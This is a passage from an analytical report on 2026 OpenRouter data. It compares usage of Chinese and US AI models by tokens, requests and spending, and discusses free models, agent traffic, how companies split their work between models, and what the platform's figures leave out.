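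US companies used the same method earlier. OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model for a two-week anonymous trial in April 2025, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). Roo Code, which makes a coding tool, had 24 hours to prepare. It had to deal with error messages and message formats that would have revealed OpenAI as the developer, and it recognised that token patterns could do so too.

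Nvidia offers a free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra under its own name. That version made up the entire US total in the July week when the reported ratio was 14.1.

### The Chinese lead without free models

If free models explained the Chinese lead, removing them from the weekly count should make it disappear. The table removes them for three weeks, with tokens in trillions. The July totals are calculated from the following week's growth rates.

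| Week (2026) | Listed Chinese | Of which free | Listed US | Of which free | Ratio | Ratio without free models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 March | 4.69 | 1.34 | 3.29 | None identified | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 13–19 July | 36.1 | 11.7 | 7.3 | At least 2.4 | 5.0 | At least 5.0 |
| 31 August–6 September | 56.7 | 5.02 | 16.5 | 3.64 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

In March, free use accounted for almost the entire lead. 宋 listed the free version of StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash second, with 1.34 trillion tokens. Without it, Chinese models would have had 3.35 trillion tokens and US models 3.29 trillion, a gap that one unlisted model could reverse.

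Usage of the free version of Hy3 was much higher in July, but so was paid usage of other Chinese models. Nemotron's exact figure for that week isn't available, but it ranked above the two Claude models that made up the rest of the US total, so it must have had at least a third of that total. Removing both free models leaves Chinese models ahead by at least five to one, and removing only Hy3 leaves them ahead by 3.3 to one.

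By early September, removing the free models made the Chinese lead proportionally larger. MiniMax's free M3 processed more tokens than Nemotron, but Nemotron made up 22% of the listed US total, while M3 made up only 9% of the listed Chinese total.

The 22nd week needs no such correction because National Business Daily had already excluded Space Bunny from the Chinese total, and the remaining 62.22 trillion tokens appear to have come entirely from paid models. Including Space Bunny would raise the ratio from 4.4 to 5.4.

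Free models affected the lead most in the spring. Removing Qwen3.6 Plus from the week of 30 March to 5 April cuts the ratio from 4.3 to 2.8. Chinese models lost the lead two weeks later, after Alibaba's models had left the chart. Since the summer, the lead has been too large for free models to explain.

This calculation removes only models that OpenRouter listed as free, so it still counts usage from promotions such as Kilo Code's free week of MiniMax M2.5 in February. It also counts paid usage that earlier giveaways helped to create, including the third or so of Hy3's tokens that remained after Tencent began charging. But removing all of a free Chinese model's tokens takes away too much if some of its users would otherwise have paid for another Chinese model.

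## Which customers and which work moved to Chinese models

Since the summer, the Chinese lead on OpenRouter has come mostly from paid use, some of it by US companies. CNBC reported in early July 2026 that US companies had sent more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, with a peak of 46%. Quartz (2026), summarising the CNBC report, put the average share at 11% for the previous twelve months and 4.5% for the first half of 2025.

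The weeks above 30% began within days of the first Chinese lead in the weekly count, and of agents overtaking people on OpenRouter.

Even at the 46% peak, US companies sent most of their tokens to non-Chinese models. This was still true in June, when Chinese models led by more than four to one in the newspaper's count. That count exaggerates the lead because it covers only a short list of models, but US companies may also have been slower than other customers to switch.

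### The 58% figure for July

Higher figures appeared later that month. In a commentary, *The AI 'death zone' is here*, venture investor Minevich (2026) put the Chinese share of US companies' tokens at a record 58% by mid-July but named no source. Gordon (2026), in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, gave 57% for one week in July and credited OpenRouter, which is probably also the source of the 58%. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) includes two more estimates, one from Bloomberg and one from GuruFocus, an investment research site.

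| Period | Chinese share of US companies' tokens | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 4.5% | CNBC, via Quartz |
| Twelve months before the surge | 11% on average | CNBC, via Quartz |
| 8 February to about the end of June 2026 | 30% to 46% | CNBC, via Quartz |
| First week of July | 63% | GuruFocus, via eWeek |
| Mid-July | 58% | Minevich |
| One week in July | 57% | Gordon |
| July | About 60% | Bloomberg, via eWeek |

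If US companies had already reached 63% in the first week of July, 58% in mid-July wasn't a record. The sources may have used different weeks, definitions of a company or lists of Chinese models.

Somebody may also have confused US companies with all customers. In the week of 13 to 19 July, the listed Chinese models had about 58% of all tokens on OpenRouter, the same as the share reported for US companies. The match may be a coincidence, but the two measures are easy to mix up. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* repeated CNBC's percentages as shares of all the platform's traffic, not just that of US companies.

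The free version of Tencent's Hy3 accounted for about 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 13 to 19 July. If it made up the same share of US companies' tokens, excluding it would cut Chinese models' share of those tokens from 58% to 48%. Companies may well use free models less than hobbyists do, which would make the drop smaller.

Gordon, eWeek and Minevich don't explain how OpenRouter decides that a customer is a US company. The method could greatly affect which customers are counted. A rule based on billing addresses would count a Chinese start-up's Delaware subsidiary as American, and a rule based on where requests come from would do the same for a Brazilian company that rents a server in Virginia.

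Token shares also don't show how many companies have changed models, because one company running many agents can use more tokens than thousands of small customers. Fortune (2026) reported that, in customer spending data from Ramp, a US corporate card provider, 6.1% of businesses that buy AI paid for a model-serving platform in July, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms offer open-source and Chinese models, but a company that pays for one may not use any Chinese models.

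*More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek topped a US spending tracker's list of "trending" suppliers in June. But a supplier can top a trending list while still small. Most US businesses that buy AI were evidently not paying for Chinese models through platforms like this tracker, even as companies on OpenRouter used them heavily.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, expects the growth to come from medium-sized companies. He argued in The Lowdown Blog's *US Companies Increasingly Turn To Cheaper Chinese AI* (2026) that most large companies already use AI, while medium-sized ones are just starting and worry about the cost.

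### Customers in China and elsewhere

Customers in China ranked fourth by tokens on OpenRouter in 2025, after customers in the United States, Singapore and Germany, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, which reported on a study of 100 trillion tokens. Nearly 5% of requests were in Chinese. Singapore has only about six million people, so its second place probably reflects companies that are registered there but do much of their work elsewhere, perhaps including some from China.

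The ranking may have changed since then, because OpenRouter processed 25 times as many tokens in the following year. But if US companies did send more than half of their tokens to Chinese models in July, customers in China can't be the main reason for the lead.

US companies don't seem to have been unusually reluctant to use Chinese models in 2025 either. These models averaged 13% of weekly tokens across the whole platform that year, and CNBC put their share among US companies at 11% over a similar period.

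### The programs that send the most tokens

In March 2026, OpenClaw ranked first among the programs that send requests to OpenRouter, with 13.7 trillion tokens. It runs agents for many kinds of work, not just programming. The next three programs were coding agents: Kilo Code with 4.98 trillion tokens, BLACKBOXAI with 1.62 trillion and Anthropic's Claude Code with 1.57 trillion. OpenClaw sent more tokens than those three combined, although some of its users were no doubt writing software too.

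In one week that month, OpenClaw sent 4.97 trillion tokens, about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic. At that volume, a change in OpenClaw's default model, or in the model its users recommend to each other, could noticeably affect the weekly count.

The leading program changed within about two months. Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* reports that Hermes Agent, an open-source program, was in first place on 26 May, with 9.9 trillion tokens to OpenClaw's 6.25 trillion. Hermes Agent sent 629 billion tokens in one day, compared with 97 billion in a week in March. That daily figure was about 12% of OpenRouter's average daily traffic in the first week of June.

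Smith points out that the ranking includes only public programs whose developers agree to take part. A bank's private agent for checking loan applications would not appear, however many tokens it used. The ranking also doesn't show which models each program called. Claude Code's tokens, for example, may have gone to other companies' models, since developers can connect the program to them.

OpenRouter also publishes a chart of the leading models for each type of task, ranked by share of spending. An expensive model can lead a category in which a cheap one processes most of the text, so the chart can't show which tasks produced the Chinese lead in tokens. The venture investor Tunguz (2025) analyzed 2025 data and found that OpenAI was the only developer with a significant share of its use in science. Tunguz thought this was a habit researchers had formed by adopting ChatGPT early.

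Many of the largest known agents are coding tools, and the biggest can do almost any office work. The available data show less clearly how much of the Chinese models' share comes from programming, as opposed to sorting documents or answering customers.

### Popular models are rarely the strongest

Chinese models led in usage in September, although no Chinese developer ranked in the top five for capability. The mismatch between capability and usage is just as clear among Chinese models.

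Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was one of the strongest Chinese models of the summer. Gordon reported that it consistently ranked among the world's top three models in Moonshot's own tests, and that it came first in one independent ranking, from Arena.AI. But K3 wasn't among OpenRouter's ten most used models in the week ending 6 September. It cost $15 per million output tokens, while Z.ai charged $0.50 for GLM 5.3 Flash, according to Fortune.

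Z.ai's models show the same pattern. That week, the cheaper GLM 5.3 Flash processed 12.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the full GLM 5.3. The most used US model was also a cheap one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In all these cases, customers preferred a cheap model to a stronger one, and nationality doesn't explain the choice between two Z.ai models. The Chinese lead seems to depend largely on Chinese developers offering more of the popular cheap models.

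Scores on Artificial Analysis's index are comparable only within the same version of the index. In June, 宋 reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had scored 51, the highest of any open-weight model. Yet MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Xiaomi called the strongest in September, scored only 46. Open-weight models hadn't become worse over the summer, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed its tests.

OpenRouter cautions that its rankings "measure adoption, not quality", and that more tokens don't necessarily mean customers prefer a model for a given task.

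### What a completed task costs

A company that wants a bug fixed cares about the total cost of a working fix, which depends on how often the model succeeds as well as the price of tokens. OpenRouter charts the typical cost of a coding-agent session by session length, but a session can end without a working result.

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs another *F*, mostly for the time someone spends noticing it and cleaning up. On average, a completed task takes 1/*p* attempts, of which (1 − *p*)/*p* fail. The expected cost is therefore *c*/*p* + *F*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

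A job of 100 average agentic requests costs about 19 cents on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak and $6.38 on Claude Opus 5.5. The success rates below are invented to show how the choice of model depends on the job. Both models are assumed to need the same number of requests.

| Job | V4.1 Flash succeeds | Opus 5.5 succeeds | V4.1 Flash cost per success | Opus 5.5 cost per success | Opus is cheaper if a failure costs more than |
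|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 99% | $0.20 | $6.44 | $147 |
| Hard | 50% | 90% | $0.38 | $7.09 | $7.55 |

The costs per success include only the models' fees. On the routine job, Opus is worth its price only if a failure is very expensive, as it might be if the agent could delete customers' records. On the hard job, $7.55 would pay for only a few minutes of a programmer's time, so using the expensive model often costs less overall.

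A company can also try the cheap model first and use the expensive one only if the result fails an automatic test. In the hard example, this would cost about $3.73 per success, roughly half as much as using Opus from the start. The saving would be smaller if the expensive model also tends to fail at the jobs the cheap one fails at, which seems likely. It would disappear if the test missed many mistakes.

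The reasoning behind dividing work between models is that simple tasks don't need a top model. Azeem Azhar, who founded the research firm Exponential View, said in a remark quoted by 宋 that nobody needs a Nobel laureate to copy a number from a receipt into a spreadsheet. The developers of Xiaobei, an open-source project, told Yicai Global that Chinese models could already handle most application work, and that they saw no need to pay tens of times as much for a top model unless a task was deeply complex.

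### Companies that divide their work

Andy Fang, technology chief of the US food delivery company DoorDash, said the company gives "lower-level work" in coding to Kimi, according to Gordon. Fang described the result as better quality at a lower cost.

Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by getting more employees to use Kimi and GLM models. Justin Summerville, a data specialist at OpenRouter, told CNBC that open-source Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less than the top US ones. If Coinbase's workload stayed the same and its entire saving came from that price difference, it must have moved between 56% and 83% of its work to Chinese models.

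It is less clear how much Airbnb relies on Chinese models. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, had said that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap", according to eWeek. In July 2026, while Congress was investigating its use of Chinese AI, Airbnb told Gordon that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models, all of them open-source and run by approved providers in the United States. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) also reported that Airbnb's AI work ran mainly on US models. Airbnb had an obvious reason to play down its use of Qwen by then, but both accounts could be true, because Chesky was describing customer service.

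Established companies and companies outside the United States were also interested. Fortune (2026) named the German engineering company Siemens among the businesses using or testing Chinese models. Xiong Wei, an internet analyst at UBS Securities, told Yicai Global that some of the world's leading technology companies had begun to consider Chinese open-source models for their workflows, and that this trend accelerated in May and June.

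Minevich recommends sending the hardest and most heavily regulated work to leading US models and high-volume work to cheap open models. Minevich puts the saving at 60% to 90% on most of a company's work but names no company that achieved it. The range matches Summerville's estimate of the price difference, so it may be that estimate applied to the work companies moved.

A company that divides its work this way can send a very large share of its tokens to Chinese models and still pay most of its money to a US developer. If a company that uses only Opus 5.5 moves 90% of its tokens to V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, its bill falls by 87%, but Anthropic still receives 79% of the smaller bill.

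### Whether Chinese models are replacing US ones

Some companies have replaced their US models completely. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reported that Lindy, a US start-up that makes an AI assistant, moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Lindy's chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the change saved millions, and GuruFocus reported that it cut the company's cost of running models by 90%.

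Eugene Cheah, who runs a platform that offers access to AI models, compared the choice to one between a Ferrari and a Honda. He told WNYC that many groups using open-source AI are content to stay one step behind the best model, and that being behind matters less as the gap shrinks. On this view, customers who now divide work between cheap and expensive models may eventually stop using the expensive ones, because each new cheap model can do more of the jobs that used to need them.

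Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, seems to have followed that path from small jobs to larger ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Krikorian first used GLM-5.2 for routine tasks such as managing email and a calendar. Within days of K3's release, Krikorian was using it for many day-to-day activities and found it "snappier" than Anthropic's more expensive Claude Fable. This is only one person's impression of a new model.

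Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that companies were already leaving premium models for cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared. It warned that the leading US models could become expensive niche products.

If Chinese models were replacing US ones outright across OpenRouter, US models should be doing less work than before. Comparing open-weight and closed-weight models gives a rough test, since the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. OpenRouter reports that open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026.

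| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Open-weight (trillions) | Closed-weight (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 23 November 2026 | 250 | 195 | 55 |

Closed-weight models lost more than two thirds of their share of usage, yet they processed about 15 times as many tokens as a year earlier and still accounted for nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. Most of the new work went to Chinese models, but the amount of work done by US models did not fall.

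The comparison is approximate, because some closed-weight models aren't American and some open-weight ones, such as Nvidia's, are. Cheap closed models such as Luna also account for part of the growth, so the growth doesn't prove that customers kept their hardest work with the most expensive models. New customers could also have offset the loss of old ones like Lindy. US developers might have grown much faster still without Chinese alternatives, though many customers would probably have used fewer tokens at US prices.

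Other evidence also suggests that companies are dividing work among models rather than replacing one supplier with another. a16z, a US venture capital firm, found in a survey that 81% of large companies were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68% less than a year before. We would expect this if companies choose different models for different jobs, although a company switching suppliers would look the same for a while.

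Bratton reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that Claude Code was keeping its lead in coding even as customers' costs surged. Many companies had adopted it between late 2025 and early 2026, often in place of two other US products, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi, so a US product that competes with Claude Code can also contain a Chinese model.

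### How easily customers switch back

In principle, OpenRouter's customers can leave Chinese models as easily as they adopted them. In the 2025 data that Tunguz examined, most models lost 60% to 70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40% to 50%, while GPT-4o Mini and DeepSeek R1 kept only 25% to 35%. GPT-4o Mini is American and DeepSeek R1 is Chinese, so these figures don't suggest that users were especially loyal or disloyal to Chinese models.

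The retention figures come from a period before agents dominated the platform, and they count users rather than tokens. A developer who asks a model one short question and never returns lowers its retention as much as a company that stops running a large agent on it.

First place changed often during 2026, which suggests that many customers who leave one open-weight model choose another. In June, Tunguz found that total use of these models rose with each group of releases and then settled at a higher level.

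Changing models can still be expensive for a company that has built a product around one. Start-ups have spent months writing code and instructions for particular Chinese models, and eWeek describes removing those models as an engineering project. A company may be able to change the model's name in seconds, but it would then have to check that its agent still calls the right tools, follows its instructions and produces results in the expected format. That work would discourage a company from moving back to a US model, even if the difference in price became much smaller.

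## The same traffic counted in requests and in dollars

Chinese models process far more tokens on OpenRouter than US models, but the two groups receive about the same number of requests, and US models almost certainly bring in more money. A request is one call to a model, whether it contains a single sentence or a whole file. Spending depends on both the number of tokens and their price.

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) orders models by tokens in its main chart and by share of spending within each type of task. A separate chart shows each developer's share of text requests.

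### One agent and a hundred chat users

Suppose a coding agent sends 100 requests in a day, and 100 people using a chat program send 10 each. The table uses OpenRouter's average request lengths for October and its average prices for the week of 9 November.

| Measure | One agent | 100 chat users | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Tokens | 8.62 million | 3.5 million | 71% |
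| Cost | $1.03 | $1.44 | 42% |

The agent uses far more tokens than the chat users, makes far fewer requests and spends somewhat less money. The spending comparison could easily reverse, because it depends on which model the agent uses. The agent would cost about an eighth as much as the chat users on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, and more than four times as much on Claude Opus 5.5.

The whole platform shows a similar pattern. In November, agentic keys accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens and 54% of spending but only 21% of requests, according to OpenRouter's annual report. The average agentic request was therefore about 14 times as long as the average request from other keys and cost about 4.4 times as much. In December 2025, agentic keys accounted for about a fifth of both tokens and spending, so the choice between the two measures mattered much less.

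### A narrow US lead in requests

央广网 reported that in the week of 30 November to 6 December, four US developers received 46.9% of text requests and four Chinese developers received 43.9%. That week, the listed Chinese models processed 6.4 times as many tokens as the listed US models.

| Country | Largest developers | Rest of the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI 21.4%, Google 17.6% | 7.9% | 46.9% |
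| China | DeepSeek 30.6% | 13.3% | 43.9% |
| Not assigned | – | – | 9.2% |

The US lead was about 245 million requests out of 8.16 billion. About 750 million requests went to developers outside the two groups of four, and Chinese developers would have drawn level if they had received about two thirds of those.

Chinese developers certainly received some of the unassigned 9.2% of requests. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were among the six developers with the most requests, which leaves room for only one more developer in the Chinese group. Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in that week's top ten by tokens, so at least two of them must be in the unassigned share. The result is close to a tie, and Chinese developers may have been slightly ahead.

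Chinese models processed many more tokens with a similar number of requests mainly because their requests were longer. The average request on OpenRouter that week had 28,800 tokens. DeepSeek's two listed models together processed about 99 trillion tokens, so requests to DeepSeek averaged at least 39,700 tokens. Requests to the four US developers averaged at most 26,000 tokens, even assuming that US models processed every token that the listed Chinese models did not.

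Agents probably explain much of the difference, since they resend their earlier work with every request. As an invented example, if agents made 40% of the requests to the Chinese developers and 5% of those to the US developers, then with October's average lengths, requests would average about 36,600 tokens for the Chinese developers and 7,600 for the US developers. The Chinese developers would lead by 4.5 to one in tokens while trailing in requests. Agents can therefore produce a large gap in tokens without making most of the requests in either group.

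The request shares also include all of a developer's models, while the token totals include only the ten most used on the platform. That cutoff undercounts US developers more if their customers are spread over more models. But it can't account for the whole difference. Even if US models had processed all 78 trillion of the unlisted tokens, Chinese models would still have led by 1.4 to one.

Requests have also grown much more slowly than tokens. 央广网 reported about 1.1 billion weekly requests a year earlier, so the number had risen roughly sevenfold. Tokens rose about 44-fold over nearly the same period, from 5.4 trillion to 235 trillion, because the average request became almost six times as long.

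### The price gap between open and closed models

Open-weight models handled 73% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 9 November, but OpenRouter reports that closed-weight models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. These shares imply that closed-weight models cost more per token on average.

Imagine that customers bought 100 tokens for $100. The closed-weight models would have processed 27 tokens for about $75, or $2.78 each. The open-weight models would have processed 73 tokens for about $25, or 34 cents each. A token on a closed-weight model therefore cost about eight times as much:

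(75 ÷ 27) ÷ (25 ÷ 73) ≈ 8.1

The result is sensitive to the inputs. If closed-weight models received 74% of spending instead of 75%, the gap would be 7.7 to one. By the week of 23 November, open-weight models had 78% of tokens, and with the same split of spending the gap would be more than ten to one.

An eightfold gap in average prices doesn't mean a closed-weight model costs eight times as much for the same job. On OpenRouter, an average new input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and an average output token costs 28 times as much as a cached one. If agents send open-weight models more repeated text, which can be cached, those models will have a lower average price even if their list prices match those of closed-weight models. Free models also lower the open-weight average. If a tenth of the open-weight tokens were free, the gap for paid use would be about 7.3 to one.

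Some open-weight models aren't Chinese and some closed-weight models aren't American, but the figures still limit how much Chinese models could have earned. Even if every dollar spent on open-weight models had gone to Chinese ones, Chinese models would also have needed about a third of the money spent on closed-weight models to reach half of all spending. That seems very unlikely when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all sell expensive closed models on the same platform. US models must therefore have been well ahead in spending, although this doesn't establish by how much.

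### Spending by developer

CodeSOTA's April estimate of spending by country is the most detailed available. It uses four weeks of data and multiplies each developer's tokens by an average price for that developer's models.

| Developer | Share of tokens | Estimated share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Six Chinese developers | 52% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenAI | 9.8% | 24.3% |
| Google | 13.3% | 7.4% |

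With xAI and Nvidia included, US developers had 37% of tokens and 78% of spending. Chinese developers led by 1.4 to 1 in tokens, but US developers led by 3.5 to 1 in spending. DeepSeek was an extreme case, with 6.3% of tokens and 0.9% of spending.

These dollar figures are estimates based on prices, and they seem too high. CodeSOTA's numbers imply an average of about $2.36 per million tokens. The actual average for paid tokens fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 by late November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). CodeSOTA may have left out the discounts for cached text. It also applied current prices to earlier weeks, so it may have counted tokens that Alibaba gave away at the start of April as paid. The shares are more reliable than the dollar amounts if the error is similar for each developer.

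Google has since passed Anthropic in customer spending, at least for one day. On Sunday 29 November, it had 51.5% of spending on the two companies' models, compared with about 14% in CodeSOTA's April estimate. This was its first lead over Anthropic, according to 中财网's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) dates the change to 30 November. Either way, the result covers only one day, and companies may buy differently on a Sunday.

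OpenRouter's head of insights credited Gemini's performance on complex coding tasks and thought price played a limited part. Google's new Gemini 4 Neon costs at least $3 per million input tokens, 20 times DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's off-peak price for new input. Some developers were evidently moving to an expensive model the same month open-weight models reached 78% of tokens.

By a rough estimate, customers spent two to four times as much on Claude Opus 5.5 as on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 in the first week of December, though Opus processed only about a ninth as many tokens (9.21 trillion against 85.9 trillion). If 90% of each model's tokens were cache reads and 1% were output, and if the DeepSeek model cost the same as the earlier V4.1 Flash did in September, customers would have spent about $6.8 million on Opus and between $1.9 million and $3.8 million on the DeepSeek model, depending on how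 much they used it at peak times.

In its report on the 30th week of the Chinese lead, the Chinese news outlet Yicai Global acknowledged that foreign models remained highly competitive for high-value paid tasks and that Chinese developers had trouble turning their traffic into revenue.

### Tokens grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold

Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold and spending on them grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84%.

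EconoTimes reported OpenRouter's finding that most of that fall came from changes in how customers used models, not from price cuts. If a closed-weight token had cost eight times as much as an open-weight one all year, the rise in the open-weight share from 31% to 78% would have cut the average price by 56% without any developer changing its prices. More caching and a move to cheaper models within each group could account for much of the rest.

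Closed-weight models still earned much more than in January. Total spending was 8.4 times as large, and they received nearly three quarters of it, so their revenue would have grown about sixfold even if they had taken every dollar in January. Sales of closed-weight models therefore rose alongside Chinese usage, at least until the autumn.

Since early October, spending has not kept pace with tokens. EconoTimes reported that in the four weeks up to mid-November, paid tokens rose 39% from the previous four weeks while spending barely changed, so the average price per paid token must have fallen by about 28%. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have started to manage their AI costs more carefully as the fashion for using as many tokens as possible faded.

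The investor and writer Paul Kedrosky saw this as evidence against the common argument that cheaper AI pays for itself through greater use. That argument is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) attributes the flat spending to a price elasticity of demand that was getting ever closer to zero.

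That overstates the change. OpenRouter's measure of elasticity had fallen sharply since the spring, but it was still 1.2 in the fourth quarter. At 1, usage grows just enough to offset lower prices, so spending stays flat. Near zero, customers would hardly use more tokens when prices fell, and spending would drop almost as fast as prices. OpenRouter's customers were still using many more tokens, but the extra tokens no longer brought in much extra money.

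### What each measure hides

Counting tokens is useful because it shows which models handle most of the text that customers want processed. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) tested the business scholar Clayton Christensen's argument that market leaders can end up offering more performance than most customers will pay for. The paper used OpenRouter's daily token data to see what buyers did rather than what they said they wanted. About 80% of the token volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more.

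The token shares fit that idea, but they understate how much expensive models matter to the companies that sell them. At list prices for new input, 3.3% of the volume at $5 per million tokens would bring in more money than the entire volume at DeepSeek's off-peak price of 15 cents.

Token counts are also a poor measure of computing, since Tencent's Hy4 preview uses about six times as many parameters to read a token as V4.1 Flash does. They are a poor measure of finished work too, because a less efficient model uses more tokens for the same task.

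Counting requests removes the effect of length, so a request in which an agent rereads a long file counts the same as a short question. Requests are probably the best of the three for measuring how often programs use a particular developer's models. But a request to label one email as spam counts as much as a request to rewrite a large program. One job for an agent can also add as many requests as a hundred questions from people, so an agent that takes many small steps will look more popular than one that does the same job in a few large ones.

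Spending is harder to inflate than token or request counts. A developer can raise both counts by giving a model away, but spending rises only if customers decide that a paid model is worth the price. Spending is therefore much better evidence than tokens of which developers can charge for their work.

Spending is worse evidence of how much work a model does. If DeepSeek halved its prices and its customers changed nothing else, spending on its models would fall by half, although customers would be getting just as much from them. A company that moves a routine job from Opus to V4.1 Flash and gets an equally good result will also appear to use less AI.

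OpenRouter's figures for paid use also leave out some traffic, including free models, resellers and customers who connect their own accounts with a provider, according to EconoTimes. Those connected accounts may belong mostly to large companies, which could make different choices from the developers who pay through OpenRouter.

Chinese developers may also receive none of the money spent on their open-weight models when another company runs them, while Anthropic can earn money from every paid request to Opus 5.5.

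## Use that OpenRouter does not see

Most AI use happens outside OpenRouter, and it doesn't necessarily divide between Chinese and US models in the same way.

### The missing channels

Yicai Global named five kinds of use that the weekly figures leave out: developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, consumer apps and web products. Subscriptions to coding tools belong on the list too. Each omission probably affects the two countries differently:

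| Where the use happens | Example | Whose use OpenRouter probably understates |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own API | A bank with an OpenAI contract | US models abroad, Chinese models in China |
| A cloud platform | A retailer that buys Gemini from Google Cloud | US models abroad, Chinese models in China |
| A subscription | A programmer who pays Anthropic monthly for Claude Code | Mostly US models, outside China |
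| A chat app or website | A student who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay | US models abroad, Chinese models in China |
| A company's own machines | An insurer that runs a downloaded Qwen model | Mostly Chinese models |

华侨网, citing the Financial Times' Chinese edition, adds that OpenRouter does not see the use of models in developers' internal systems. For instance, if Tencent uses one of its Hy models to help run WeChat, OpenRouter has no record of it.

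A subscription usually gives a programmer a large usage allowance for a fixed monthly fee. Subscribers have good reason to use up that allowance before buying tokens elsewhere, so the heaviest users of a US coding tool may send very little through OpenRouter.

Some of the missing use involves the same Chinese models that do well on OpenRouter. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, launched an office product called Doubao Work on 25 August 2026. It offers Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models alongside ByteDance's own Doubao models. *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026) reported that Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users by 18 November. When one of them asks DeepSeek to summarise a contract, the tokens don't appear in OpenRouter's ranking.

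### Who chooses a router

A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and avoid OpenRouter's 5.5% fee on credit purchases. OpenRouter saves a lot of trouble for companies that want to compare Claude with several cheaper models. Its customers are therefore likely to care more about price, and to be more willing to switch models, than AI customers in general.

This is a selection effect, because whether people appear in the data is related to which models they use. Outside China, it probably makes Chinese models look more popular than they are, because loyal customers of US developers are the most likely to be missing.

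OpenRouter's customers also do an unusual amount of programming. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) cites a study by OpenRouter and a16z in which programming rose from 11% of usage in early 2024 to more than half. Yang, who teaches strategy at the business school CEIBS, concludes that the heavy users are mostly experienced developers and industry experts, not ordinary consumers.

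The size of the bias depends on how much of the usage of each country's models goes through OpenRouter. If *R* is the true ratio of Chinese to US model usage, *c* is the share of Chinese models' usage that goes through OpenRouter and *u* is the share for US models, the ratio on OpenRouter is *R* × *c*/*u*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that customers outside China send 600 trillion tokens a week to US models and 400 trillion to Chinese ones. If 5% of the US usage and 30% of the Chinese usage goes through OpenRouter, the platform will record 30 trillion tokens for US models and 120 trillion for Chinese ones. Chinese models will lead by four to one on OpenRouter, although US models lead by 1.5 to one among all these customers.

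Using the newspaper's ratio, US models were ahead overall in the 22nd week only if *c* was more than 4.4 times *u*. The more realistic estimate for the whole platform is 2.3 to one, which lowers that threshold to 2.3 times.

### Downloads and use inside China

Two other gaps in OpenRouter's data make Chinese models look less popular than they are. One is the use of downloaded models, which OpenRouter doesn't record. Any company that runs a language model entirely on its own machines must use an open-weight model or train its own, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

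Yang says this kind of private use, which does not appear in public usage rankings, is growing very quickly among Chinese insurers, manufacturers, government bodies and phone makers. Open-source licences let these organisations use the models, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, lets them use cheaper hardware. Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend have also become easier to use with the models.

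OpenRouter also misses much of the use within China. Chinese companies and consumers mostly use domestic models, since ChatGPT and Claude aren't officially available in mainland China, and they have little need for a US router to reach domestic models. The clearest example is ByteDance, which reports far more tokens for its Doubao models than OpenRouter handles for all models together, yet had no model in OpenRouter's top ten in the first week of September.

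### OpenRouter beside the largest companies

Google, ByteDance and others occasionally publish token totals, usually with their financial results or at a product launch. The table converts these totals to tokens per week and compares them with OpenRouter's 146 trillion in the 22nd week. The OpenAI and Microsoft figures are much older than the others, and both companies' totals have probably grown a lot since.

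| Source | Period | Reported figure | Tokens per week (trillions) | Multiple of OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
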